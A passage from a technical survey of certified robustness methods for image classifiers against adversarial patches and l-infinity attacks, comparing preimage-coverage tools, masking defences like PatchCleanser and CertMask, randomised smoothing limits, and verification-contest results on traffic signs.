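| ε = 0.06 | 100%, 2, 3 s | 100%, 2, 3 s |
| ε = 0.07 | 75.2%, 247, 131 s | 75.6%, 40, 29 s |
| ε = 0.08 | 75.1%, 522, 306 s | 75.1%, 290, 218 s |
| ε = 0.09 | 16.5%, 733, 507 s | 75.1%, 563, 366 s |
| 3 × 3 patch, centre | 100%, 1, 3 s | 100%, 1, 3 s |
| 4 × 4 patch, centre | 38.2%, 678, 456 s | 42.7%, 678, 514 s |
| 7 × 7 patch, corner | 84.2%, 7, 6 s | 86.1%, 7, 6 s |
| 8 × 7 patch, corner | 3.3%, 956, 489 s | 21.4%, 954, 677 s |

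PREMAP reached its target for ε up to 0.08 without the multipliers and up to 0.09 with them. Running times rise steeply with ε in both versions. Ignoring the limits at black and white, the volume of the l-infinity ball grows by a factor of about 10⁵² between ε = 0.06 and ε = 0.07, so nearly all of the larger ball lies outside the smaller one.

The number of polytopes needed rises even more sharply for patches. One polytope was enough for a 3 by 3 patch at the centre, but with 16 pixels PREMAP used 678 and still covered less than half of the preimage. In the corner, it could handle 49 free pixels but not 56. A corner patch mostly covers background, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels influence the output more and leave more neurons unstable.

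The PREMAP paper also compares PREMAP with α,β-CROWN on two smaller l-infinity balls. At ε = 0.026, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 3.4 seconds and PREMAP reported 100% coverage in 2.6 seconds. At ε = 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported 100% coverage in 3 seconds using two polytopes.

Zhang and colleagues say that PREMAP's 100% result holds "up to sampling error". Every random image they drew was in one of the two polytopes, but this does not prove that the polytopes contain the whole ball. PREMAP, which ran in seconds, may therefore not have solved the problem that the strongest verifier failed to solve.

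One can easily check whether a single polytope contains the whole attack set by computing the lowest value of each linear bound over that set and confirming that it is positive. With two polytopes and one split, the same check requires a few small linear programs. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a check at ε = 0.04. It would probably have failed, because α,β-CROWN uses the same kind of bounds and optimises them for this purpose.

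### Faster splitting in PREMAP2

PREMAP was too slow for convolutional networks, which have many more ReLUs than fully connected ones. Björklund and colleagues made several changes to reduce the number of splits and the time each one takes.

One change in PREMAP2 is to use each split to narrow the ranges of earlier neurons and pixels. Suppose a neuron can be on only if 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 2, and both pixels range from 0 to 1. When the split sets the neuron to on, x₁ must be at least 0.5, because x₂ can contribute at most 1. PREMAP2 works backwards through the layers this way, then recomputes the ranges of later neurons. This method resembles the clipping step in α,β-CROWN, but starts from a split rather than the bound on the margin.

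The choice of neuron changed as well. PREMAP's rule produces evenly sized regions, but it does not consider whether a split will tighten the bounds. PREMAP2 combines four scores that measure how much error a neuron's relaxation introduces:

- **Gap** is the height of the upper line above the ReLU at zero, which equals −lu/(u − l) for a neuron with range l to u. A range from −2 to 2 gives 1, while a range from −0.1 to 2 gives about 0.1.
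- **Under** is the error of the linear bound at the lowest possible input, l, multiplied by the neuron's effect on the margin.
- **Area** measures the error over the whole negative part of the range.
- **Extra** averages the error over the random images that switch the neuron off, so it gives little weight to inputs that hardly ever occur.

The researchers tried random combinations of ten scores and fitted a model to predict which would raise coverage fastest. The best combination gave "extra" the highest weight, followed by "area", "under" and "gap". PREMAP's even-split rule was associated with slower progress. The researchers tuned these weights on the same kinds of tasks they later used to compare the programs, which may slightly favour PREMAP2.

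PREMAP2 also replenishes its random images. PREMAP draws one large sample at the start, and each split divides it further. After ten even splits, only about ten of every 10,000 images are left in each region, too few to estimate a volume or adjust the slopes reliably. PREMAP2 first draws new images from the whole attack set and keeps those that land in the region. If too few do, it switches to hit-and-run sampling, which starts from an image inside the region, picks a random direction, and jumps to a random point on the part of that line inside the region. It takes several steps before recording an image, because neighbouring steps are similar.

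Finally, PREMAP2 uses random images to skip some of the analysis. It discards a region if the network mislabels every random image in it, since probably little of the region is safe. If a neuron is on for every random image in a region, or off for every one, PREMAP2 fixes it in that state without analysing the part of the region where it would be in the opposite state. It can fix many neurons at once this way.

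Björklund and colleagues switched off these changes one at a time and found that the new scores helped most, followed by the shortcuts. Narrowing earlier ranges made little difference, partly because the extra computation used up much of the time saved. They suggest turning off this narrowing for larger networks.

### Results on traffic signs

The main patch experiment used GTSRB images of 32 by 32 pixels, with rectangular patches between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6. Each run was limited to 10 minutes on one graphics card and counted as completed if the estimated coverage reached 90%. The comparison included ProbSpec, a program that splits input ranges instead of neurons.

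| Program | Fully connected: completed | Mean time | Convolutional: completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 50% | 310 s | 36% | 392 s |
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 109 s | 70% | 204 s |
| ProbSpec | 29% | 396 s | 13% | 488 s |

PREMAP2 completed almost twice as many cases as PREMAP on the convolutional network and took about half as long. Most of the cases ProbSpec completed were easy and needed no splitting.

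Unfinished runs on the convolutional network usually covered very little. PREMAP2 averaged 71% coverage over all its cases. The 70% of cases that finished each reached at least 90%, so the rest can have averaged at most about 27%. A user can stop the program at any time and keep a partial answer, but on hard images that answer often covers almost nothing.

The programs can also compute outer approximations, which contain the whole preimage, so any image in the attack set that lies outside one is certain to fool the network. The target was an outer approximation at most 10% larger than the preimage. PREMAP2 reached this target in 94% of cases on both networks, but many of these were trivial because the attack set itself was already small enough. In those cases, the network labelled more than 90% of all possible patch patterns correctly.

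Each run covered a single random position. At the convolutional network's mean of 204 seconds, all 729 positions of a 6 by 6 patch would take about 41 hours per image. This estimate is rough because the mean includes smaller patches and counts unfinished runs as ending at the time limit. The 70% completion rate also doesn't show how many images would be completed at every position, because patches near the centre of a sign were much harder than those near the edge, and a full analysis would have to include all the central ones.

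The windows that reduced the number of queries for ordinary proofs do not work for coverage, because 90% coverage of an 8 by 8 window does not guarantee any coverage of the 6 by 6 patches inside it. Each patch leaves the window's other pixels at their original values, so its patterns have zero volume within the window and could all lie in the uncovered part. The program would have to estimate coverage separately for each patch, although it could reuse the polytopes.

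The same applies to l-infinity balls: 75% coverage at ε = 0.08 does not guarantee any coverage at 0.07.

### High coverage does not stop an attacker

Testing random images from the attack set is a poor way to measure robustness in high dimensions. Suppose that a classifier's margin is 1 minus the change in the input to the earlier neuron, which has 784 weights of size 1/28. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can raise that input by 2.8, and any increase above 1 fools the classifier. But by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, fewer than one random image in 10²¹ fools it.

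PREMAP would report 100% coverage for this classifier, because no sample of feasible size would contain an attack. Its polytope would be correct, and its coverage estimate would be accurate to every digit it could print, but projected gradient descent would still find an attack immediately.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) argue in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that worst-case robustness is too strict for practical networks. They define a probabilistic version that explicitly assumes inputs come from a non-adversarial distribution. This assumption suits random sensor noise but not patch attacks, where the attacker chooses the patch's pattern and location.

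Uniformly random pixels are a poor model even of accidental changes, because a random patch looks like television static, whereas dirt and stickers usually have large areas of similar colour. Single-colour patches have zero volume among all patch patterns, so a program can report 100% coverage without guaranteeing the label for any single-colour patch. The polytopes are more useful here than the percentage, because anyone can check whether a particular sticker lies inside one.

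Björklund and colleagues let users give some images more weight than others when estimating volumes. In one test on a dark photograph of a sign, they gave less weight to patches brighter than anything else in the picture. They also modelled a sunbeam as a triangular patch whose pixels could only get brighter. These patches are closer to what a camera might record, although the pixels still vary independently.

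Their other experiments show how rarely a random patch changes the label. They placed 4 by 4 patches on a grid over various images and estimated the safe share at each position to find which parts of the image influenced the classification. On a speed-limit sign, the share was slightly lower near the "5", which distinguishes the sign from other speed limits. For a set of images that each combined a sign with three unrelated photographs, about a fifth of the analyses found no patch that changed the label at any position. A patch designed to change the label might still have succeeded on some of those images.

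Confidence intervals do not solve this problem. PREMAP2 computes them by bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws from the existing sample and recalculates the volumes. With 2,000 random images, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks. But if all 2,000 images lie in the polytopes, every redraw also gives 100%, and the interval has zero width. A standard calculation would show only that, with 95% confidence, less than about 0.15% of the preimage is uncovered.

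PREMAP2's shortcuts make it even riskier to treat 100% reported coverage as a proof of safety. When a neuron has the same state for every randomly sampled image, the program fixes it in that state and drops the region where it has the other state. The inner approximation remains valid because it excludes the dropped region. But attacks may be concentrated in a small region that contains no samples, and dropping that region would not change the reported coverage.

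Zhang and colleagues' claim that their quantitative guarantees are exact and not statistical also needs care. Their soundness proof assumes that the exact volume of the polytopes is known, but the algorithm as described estimates it from samples. The method guarantees the label inside each valid polytope, but a statement such as "at least 90% of the attack set is safe" is subject to sampling error.

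### Exact volumes

ProbSpec avoids this error. It implements the algorithm from *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024), which bounds the probability that a network's output meets a condition. The algorithm splits the input set into boxes and runs bound propagation on each. To get a lower bound on the safe share of the set, it adds up the boxes in which it proves every input safe. To get an upper bound, it subtracts the boxes in which it proves every input unsafe from the whole set. The gap between the two bounds is the share of undecided boxes, which the algorithm keeps splitting.

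The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, so these bounds need no sampling. In the two-neuron example, the linear bound proves that the box with x₁ between −1 and −0.5 is safe. This box takes up a quarter of the square, so at least 25% of the square is safe. The method also works for non-uniform distributions, as long as the program can calculate the probability of each box.

Splitting the input ranges works well when there are few inputs. On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, Boetius and colleagues' method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier sound method. On images, splitting soon produces too many boxes, which is why ProbSpec completed so few of the traffic-sign cases. Halving every range in a 3 by 3 colour patch, for example, produces 134 million boxes.

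A program could combine the two approaches by splitting on neurons and then computing a guaranteed lower bound on the volume of each polytope, such as the volume of a box that fits inside it. But in high dimensions, even the largest such box may fill only a tiny part of the polytope.

### Guarantees with a small chance of error

Other methods are uncertain about the label as well as the volume. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) introduces RF-ProVe, which runs the network on 20,000 random inputs instead of computing bounds on it. RF-ProVe then trains a set of decision trees to predict which inputs have the desired output. Each tree divides the input set into boxes, and RF-ProVe selects the boxes in which every training point had the desired output.

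A box with few training points may look safe by luck, so the program tests it on up to n new random points and keeps it only if they all pass. The number of points is

n = ln δ / ln R.

If less than a share R of the box were safe, n random points would all pass with probability below Rⁿ, so n is chosen to make Rⁿ at most δ. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this takes 1,379 points, regardless of the number of inputs. If they all pass, the box is at least 99.5% safe with 99.9% confidence.

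On an eight-input controller for formation flight, RF-ProVe reached 90.1% coverage in 66 seconds using 136 boxes, and about 0.3% of their volume was unsafe. PREMAP covered 78.7% in 656 seconds using 1,002 polytopes, and none of their volume was unsafe. Marzari and colleagues left out image classifiers, arguing that regions of pixel space are less meaningful for safety analysis. They tested how the method scales on artificial problems with up to 30 inputs.

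Their coverage theorem is much weaker in high dimensions. It guarantees coverage of ((k − 2)/k)ᴺ, where N is the number of inputs and k describes how wide the safe boxes are relative to the finest grid the trees can produce. With k = 100, the guarantee is 85% for eight inputs, 11% for the 108 values of a 6 by 6 colour patch, and about 0.00001% for an MNIST digit.

The theorem also requires enough training points to fill every cell of the grid. The experiments used trees of depth 5, and at that depth eight inputs would require more than 10¹⁵ points. The experiments had only 20,000, so the guarantee does not apply and the reported coverage again comes from sampling.

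RF-ProVe would almost certainly find no failures during training if it were run on the classifier that fewer than one random image in 10²¹ could fool. The trees would have nothing to separate, so the program would return the entire l-infinity ball as one box. That box would satisfy the statistical guarantee even though it contained every attack.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) also uses random samples, but for networks that label every pixel of an image, such as those that pick out the road in a street scene. It uses conformal inference, which turns a sample of errors into a limit for future errors. For example, if 999 random errors are sorted from smallest to largest, a new error from the same distribution will be no larger than the 990th with a probability of at least 99%. The method only has to run the network, so it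 can handle models far too large for bound propagation. Its guarantee applies to images drawn from the chosen distribution, so it does not cover an image chosen by an attacker.

Webb and colleagues' own estimator, adaptive multi-level splitting, does more to look for rare failures. It starts with a random sample of images from the attack set, keeps those with the smallest margins, say the lowest tenth, and copies them. It then changes the copies at random, accepting only changes that keep the margin below the level already reached, and again keeps the lowest tenth. If the margin becomes negative after 22 such rounds, the estimated share of attacks is about 0.1²², or 10⁻²². Ordinary sampling would need more than 10²² images to find one such attack.

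Any failure the program finds is a real attack, which proves that the classifier is not robust. If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold before the margin becomes negative, the program stops and reports zero. Webb and colleagues describe this outcome as only a statistical estimate that no attack exists. Ruling out attacks still requires a proof that covers every image in the set.

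## Changing the classifier so that the proof is cheap

The methods described so far prove robustness by bounding the values a network's neurons can take. Another approach is to run the network on several altered copies or regions of the image, so that an attacker can influence only some of the answers, and then combine them. Proving that this whole procedure is robust takes little more than ordinary runs of the network, but the network itself remains as easy to fool as before.

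### Counting the votes a patch can reach

A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the receptive fields in the last layer are 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the usual 224 by 224 input. A small patch can therefore affect most of the features. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked this network with patches covering 3% of each ImageNet photograph, and the network mislabelled 99.9% of the attacked images.

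PatchGuard instead uses networks with small receptive fields, for example 17 by 17 pixels. Each region produces its own local scores for the classes, and a final step combines them. If the fields are r pixels wide and start s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can reach at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

of them in each direction.

Suppose a classifier for 32 by 32 pixel images of traffic signs uses regions of 8 by 8 pixels that start every 4 pixels. There are seven rows of seven regions, and each region casts one vote. A 5 by 5 patch overlaps at most three regions in each direction, so it can change at most nine of the 49 votes. If "30" has 31 votes, "80" has 12 and other classes share the remaining six, the attacker's best move is to turn nine votes for "30" into votes for "80". "30" still wins by 22 votes to 21, so the label doesn't change.

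In general, the label is safe if its lead is more than twice the number of votes the patch can reach. Here the patch can reach 9 votes, so a lead of more than 18 is safe. With 30 votes against 13, the lead would be 17 and the attack might succeed. A 6 by 6 patch, which is one pixel wider, can reach four regions in each direction, or 16 votes instead of 9, so the lead would have to exceed 32.

Ordinary networks average the local scores, so a single huge score can outweigh all the others. Xiang and colleagues found that successful patches produce extremely large scores. BagCert, a defence by Metzen and Yatsura (2021), prevents one score from dominating by taking a majority vote. PatchGuard looks for regions with abnormally strong evidence for a class and removes them before adding up the remaining scores. The attacker can then either make the patch's scores large, so that PatchGuard removes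 them, or keep them too small to decide the result.

De-randomised smoothing (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets a similar effect from a network with large receptive fields by showing it only a small part of the image at a time and hiding ("ablating") the rest. If each vote comes from a vertical band 4 pixels wide, and a band starts at every column of an image 32 pixels wide (wrapping around at the edge), a patch 5 pixels wide overlaps 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands.

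All these defences make the network classify an image from small pieces, which greatly reduces its accuracy. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, PatchGuard reaches about 55% and BagCert 45%, compared with over 80% for standard networks.

### Why agreement under two masks is enough

Masking does the opposite, hiding one part of the image and leaving the rest visible. A defender who knew where the patch was could cover it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) handles an unknown position with a set of overlapping masks, arranged like the windows that reduced the number of verification queries earlier, so that at least one mask covers the patch wherever it is. For a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image, 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels are enough.

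To label an image, PatchCleanser does the following:

1. It runs the network under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask. If the label stays the same under all of them, it returns that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

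The certificate requires the network to label the unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. With 36 masks, there are 666 pairs in total. If the network's label is correct for all of them, PatchCleanser returns the correct label for every patch of the assumed size, at every position.

For the proof, let M be a mask that covers the patch. The attacked image under M is identical to the unaltered image under M, so the network labels it correctly, with or without a second mask. Step 1 therefore cannot return a wrong label, because the correct label under M would break the agreement.

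Step 2 cannot return a wrong label either. Suppose some other mask D gives a wrong label. PatchCleanser tries M as one of the second masks with D, and M hides the patch, which makes the label correct. Adding M therefore changes the label, so D fails the test.

Step 3 could return a wrong label only if the majority were wrong. But then M would differ from the majority and would have passed the test in step 2, so PatchCleanser would already have returned the correct label.

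The proof uses no property of the network except that it always gives the same image the same label. The proof therefore works for any architecture, and for the rounded arithmetic of a real computer as long as repeated runs give identical results.

### Can one round of masks do the same?

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) uses only one round of masking. It arranges the masks so that k of them cover each possible patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

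Lyu and colleagues report gains of up to 13.4 percentage points in certified accuracy over PatchCleanser. That figure is for a vision transformer on ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image and k = 6, where CertMask reaches 75.5% and PatchCleanser 62.1%. (Their results also include larger gaps, such as 18.5 points for a ResNet with 3% patches.)

The paper's four theorems concern only the placement and number of masks, and do not prove that the vote returns the correct label. The paper also does not spell out the test that an image must pass to count as certified. The natural test, that the network labels the image correctly under each mask applied alone, is too weak.

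To see why, imagine road signs that show the speed limit twice, on the left and on the right, too far apart for one mask to hide both numbers. A network that can classify a sign from either number alone will label "30" and "80" signs correctly under any one mask. But an image with "80" on the left and "30" on the right could be a "30" sign with a patch on the left or an "80" sign with a patch on the right. Any procedure, whatever its voting rule or k, returns one label for this image, so it will be wrong in at least one of the two cases. PatchCleanser would certify neither sign, because two masks can hide both numbers.

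Correct labels under every single mask are enough to detect an attack. If a patch changes the label, the mask that covers it changes the label back, and the disagreement can trigger an alarm. Minority Reports, an earlier defence, works this way. When Xiang and colleagues tested it with PatchCleanser's masks on the same ImageNet task, it certified 74.3% of images, close to CertMask's 75.5%. For 3% patches, CertMask's certified accuracy also falls from 78.6% at k = 1 to 74.0% at k = 6, as expected if each additional mask is another chance to fail the test. The reported gain may therefore come mostly from certifying a weaker property. Until someone publishes a proof for the voting rule, CertMask's figures are not comparable with PatchCleanser's.

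The claimed speed advantage is doubtful as well. CertMask's running time grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But CertMask uses far more masks. By the paper's formula, the 2% setting needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 runs PatchCleanser needs at worst. Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

PatchCleanser also has a variant whose worst-case number of classifier runs grows only linearly with the number of masks. It picks two masks that give different labels, applies both, and drops at least one of them depending on the result. A mask that covers the patch is never dropped, because every pair that includes it gives the correct label. With 36 masks, the variant needs at most 71 runs. It has the same certificate but slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images.

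### Accuracy by patch size, and what it costs

The table gives certified accuracy in percent for one square patch at any position. The last two columns give accuracy on unaltered images. The figures for the first three defences come from the PatchCleanser experiments. PatchCleanser and CertMask use the same kind of vision transformer, which reaches 84.8% on ImageNet and 99.0% on CIFAR-10 without a defence.

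| Defence | ImageNet, 1% patch | ImageNet, 2% | ImageNet, 3% | CIFAR-10, 0.4% | CIFAR-10, 2.4% | Unaltered, ImageNet (2%) | Unaltered, CIFAR-10 (2.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagCert | 27.8 | 22.7 | 18.0 | 72.9 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 86.0 |
| PatchGuard | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 54.6 | 83.9 |
| PatchCleanser | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 98.7 |
| CertMask (vote unproved) | 77.6 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 97.7 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 98.8 |

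On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy of BagCert or PatchGuard without any attack. Lyu and colleagues report that better training has since raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy to 64.9% for patches covering 2% of the image. Certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and to 20.5% for patches of 112 by 112, which cover a quarter of the image.

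On CIFAR-10, a 2.4% patch is 5 by 5 pixels. Interval training against patches certified about 30% at this size, with much smaller networks. The comparison is not exact, because PatchCleanser enlarges the images to 224 by 224 pixels before masking them. This blends neighbouring pixels, so a 5 by 5 patch in the original image can affect a slightly larger region than the masks allow for.

The main drawback of masking is the time it takes. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured several defences on one graphics card, using ImageNet and 2% patches.

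| Defence | Unaltered | Certified | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, a fast version | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181 |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |

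PatchCURE uses small receptive fields in the first part of the network, which runs once per image. It then applies PatchCleanser's masks to the resulting features, so only the remaining layers run again for each mask. The defence is almost as fast as an undefended network if the masks are applied near the end of the network, and is the same as PatchCleanser if they are applied at the start. Positions in between trade speed against accuracy.

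### Traffic signs need special training

Masking works less well when the label depends on a small detail. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 GTSRB images, with patches covering 2.4% of each image. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% of the images for a small convolutional network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50.

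A mask big enough to cover the patch can also hide the symbol in the middle of the sign. For the small network, a mask near the border caused errors about 3% of the time, but each of the four central masks caused errors 50% to 59% of the time. None of the 651 speed-limit signs passed the test.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images with random pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, choosing central masks more often. This raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for the ResNet-50, without changing the defence or its proof. Earlier, on photographs of house numbers, training with random masks had raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy for a ResNet from 0.9% to 65.3%.

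An undefended, normally trained ResNet-50 labelled 99.2% of the unaltered signs correctly, while the version with masks and special training reached 93.7%. The guarantee for 60% of the signs therefore comes with a 5.5-point drop in ordinary accuracy and requires up to 666 runs per image. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once, and they do not report how many speed-limit signs pass after the new training. Those signs are the hardest case because two masks can hide most of both digits, and a network cannot reliably tell one speed limit from another without them.

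Even so, this covers all 43 classes and every patch position, on a network with 23.6 million weights. The neuron-level proofs described earlier for patches on traffic signs covered fewer than 30 signs and a network with 343 ReLUs.

### What the certificate covers

A PatchCleanser certificate applies to the network together with its masks and decision rule. If a carmaker certified this procedure but then ran the network alone to save time, it would have no guarantee.

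The certificate also assumes a maximum patch size. If the real patch is larger, it may not fit under any mask, and the proof no longer applies. Assuming a larger patch than necessary is safe but lowers certified accuracy, because it requires larger masks.

The patch's shape also matters, because a long thin strip does not fit under a square mask. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels. On 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 49.8% against all these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against squares alone. It certified 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each, which required pairs of masks instead of single masks.

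Certified accuracy is measured on labelled test images, but a camera on the road has no correct labels. A running system could instead check whether the label stays the same under every pair of masks. If it does, the label is safe even if the image already contains a patch. But *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the original image was certifiable and a patch has changed the network's label, this check always fails, because hiding the patch changes the label back. PatchCleanser will return the correct label for such an image, but the system cannot tell that the label is guaranteed.

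MRCert solves this by checking combinations of up to four masks. In a test with 16 by 16 pixel patches on ImageNet, it returned a correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images on which the attack had fooled the network, while PatchCURE did so for none. MRCert's stricter checks reduced certified accuracy on unaltered images to 57.8%, compared with 63.5% for PatchCURE.

### Adding noise against l-infinity attacks

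An l-infinity attack can change every pixel, so no mask can remove it. The corresponding defence, randomised smoothing, runs the network on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. As with masking, the result is a new classifier, and the proof works for any network.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the most common label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change to the image with a Euclidean length (l2 norm) below

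R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

A program has to estimate p from random samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1% per image. The theorem then uses this estimate to cover every image within the radius, whereas sampling the attack set directly can miss rare attacks. Certifying an image can take 100,000 runs of the network.

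On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at R = 0.5. But this radius limits the Euclidean length, and an l-infinity attack that changes each of d pixel values by ε can have a length of ε√d. A radius of R therefore guarantees only

ε = R/√d.

For MNIST, with 784 values per image, this means dividing by 28, and for a 32 by 32 colour traffic sign, with 3,072 values, by about 55. The radius of 0.58 then covers changes of 0.021 per pixel on MNIST and 0.0105, or less than three grey levels out of 255, on a traffic sign. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph the divisor is 388, so R = 0.5 covers a third of one grey level.

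Covering ε = 8/255 on a traffic sign would require R = 1.74. At p = 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.75, or three quarters of the range from black to white, and few networks could identify a speed limit under that much noise.

A more careful conversion would not remove this limit. Consider again a neuron with 784 weights, each either +1/28 or −1/28, and suppose that the label changes if the neuron's input rises by 0.58. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves this input by a random amount with the same standard deviation, so the label stays the same with probability p = 0.99. An l-infinity attacker can move the input by 28ε and succeeds at ε = 0.021, the value the formula gives. A second network might depend on a single pixel and change its label when that pixel rises by 0.58. It has the same p, but it is robust up to ε = 0.58. A certificate based only on p must be valid for both networks,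 so it cannot guarantee robustness beyond ε = 0.021 for either.

### Could another kind of noise do better?

Three results from 2020 limit what a different choice of noise can achieve, each under its own conditions:

- Yang, Duan and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, consider certificates that use only the probabilities of the labels under noise. When the number of inputs d is large, no noise distribution gives useful certified accuracy at l-infinity radii beyond the order of 1/√d.
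- Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that the largest certifiable radius shrinks at the same rate for a broad class of distributions that draw each pixel's noise independently in the same way. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.
- Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, require the noise to protect every possible base network. For a fixed gap between the top two classes, its standard deviation must then grow in proportion to ε√d in 99% of the pixels, and eventually it drowns out the image.

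These results apply to certificates that use very little information about the network, and do not rule out l-infinity certificates in general. Networks trained with interval bounds can already be certified on about 98% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.1, where smoothing at p = 0.99 would need noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. The published replies to these results are attempts to use more information about the network.

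*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also measures the gradient of the probabilities, which is how they change as the image changes. This would separate the two networks in the example above, because the first network's gradient is spread over all 784 pixels and the second's is concentrated on one. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that the barrier comes from the certificates and not from smoothing itself. It proves that testing a network with several noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the best possible one for that network.

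This result is theoretical, and collecting enough information about a network with thousands of inputs may be impractical. No certificate can exceed the true robustness of the smoothed classifier, which is still 0.021 for the network with 784 equal weights.

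## Judging a reported result

A correct verification result can still mislead, because a short summary leaves out most of the conditions behind it. In the 2025 round of the annual verification contest, for example, α,β-CROWN solved 96% of the traffic-sign problems, but every one of those solutions was an attack, and no tool proved the classifier robust on any sign.

### The contest's traffic signs

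Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan contributed these problems in 2023. They trained three networks on all 43 GTSRB classes and also tested two of them on Belgian and Chinese signs.

| Input size | Weights | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 | 1.01 million | 81.5% | – | – |
| 48 × 48 | 0.91 million | 95.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| 64 × 64 | 1.78 million | 96.5% | 88.2% | 81.5% |

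The benchmark uses three randomly chosen test images for each network and allows every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 grey levels. The nine images and five radii give 45 cases. Each case has a limit of 480 seconds because the contest caps each benchmark at six hours.

The next table combines results from *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* with those of Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

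| Contest | Proofs by any tool | Attacks by α,β-CROWN | Attacks by other tools | Left open by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 42 | Marabou 19, PyRAT 8 | 3 |
| 2025 | 0 | 43 | none | 2 |
| 2026 | 0 | 36 | Vibecheck 22, PyRAT 1 | 9 |

The images may have changed, so the fall from 43 attacks to 36 does not show that α,β-CROWN got worse. Several tools solved all 62 cases in an aircraft maintenance benchmark in both years, but with 39 proofs in 2025 and 45 in 2026. At least some benchmarks therefore draw new cases each year. In 2026 the organisers also tightened their rules for accepting attacks.

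The zeros are weak evidence of how well the tools can prove robustness, because in 2025 the attacks left at most two cases where a proof was still possible.

### Why binarised networks are unusual

In these binarised networks, the weights and the values passed between layers are all +1 or −1. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sign of the total. Together, the two larger networks also have a few thousand batch normalisation parameters that aren't limited to +1 or −1.

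This suits programs that solve logic puzzles. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with weights +1, −1 and +1. Let A stand for "the first input is +1", B for "the second is −1" and C for "the third is +1". The neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two of these are true:

(A or B) and (A or C) and (B or C)

A logic solver can work with such formulas without rounding. Batch normalisation is easy to encode because only the sign of its result matters, so the solver can replace it with a different threshold. The first layer is harder to encode because it receives grey levels instead of +1 and −1. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) describes this kind of encoding and an extension of Marabou that handles networks with both binarised and ordinary layers.

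Linear bounds work badly here because the sign function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If a ReLU's input runs from −0.06 to 0.06, the upper line is at most 0.03 too high. For the sign function, any line that stays above the graph must reach 1 at zero, so just below zero the error is 2, however narrow the input range. Reducing ε leaves fewer neurons unstable, but it doesn't make the remaining unstable ones easier to bound.

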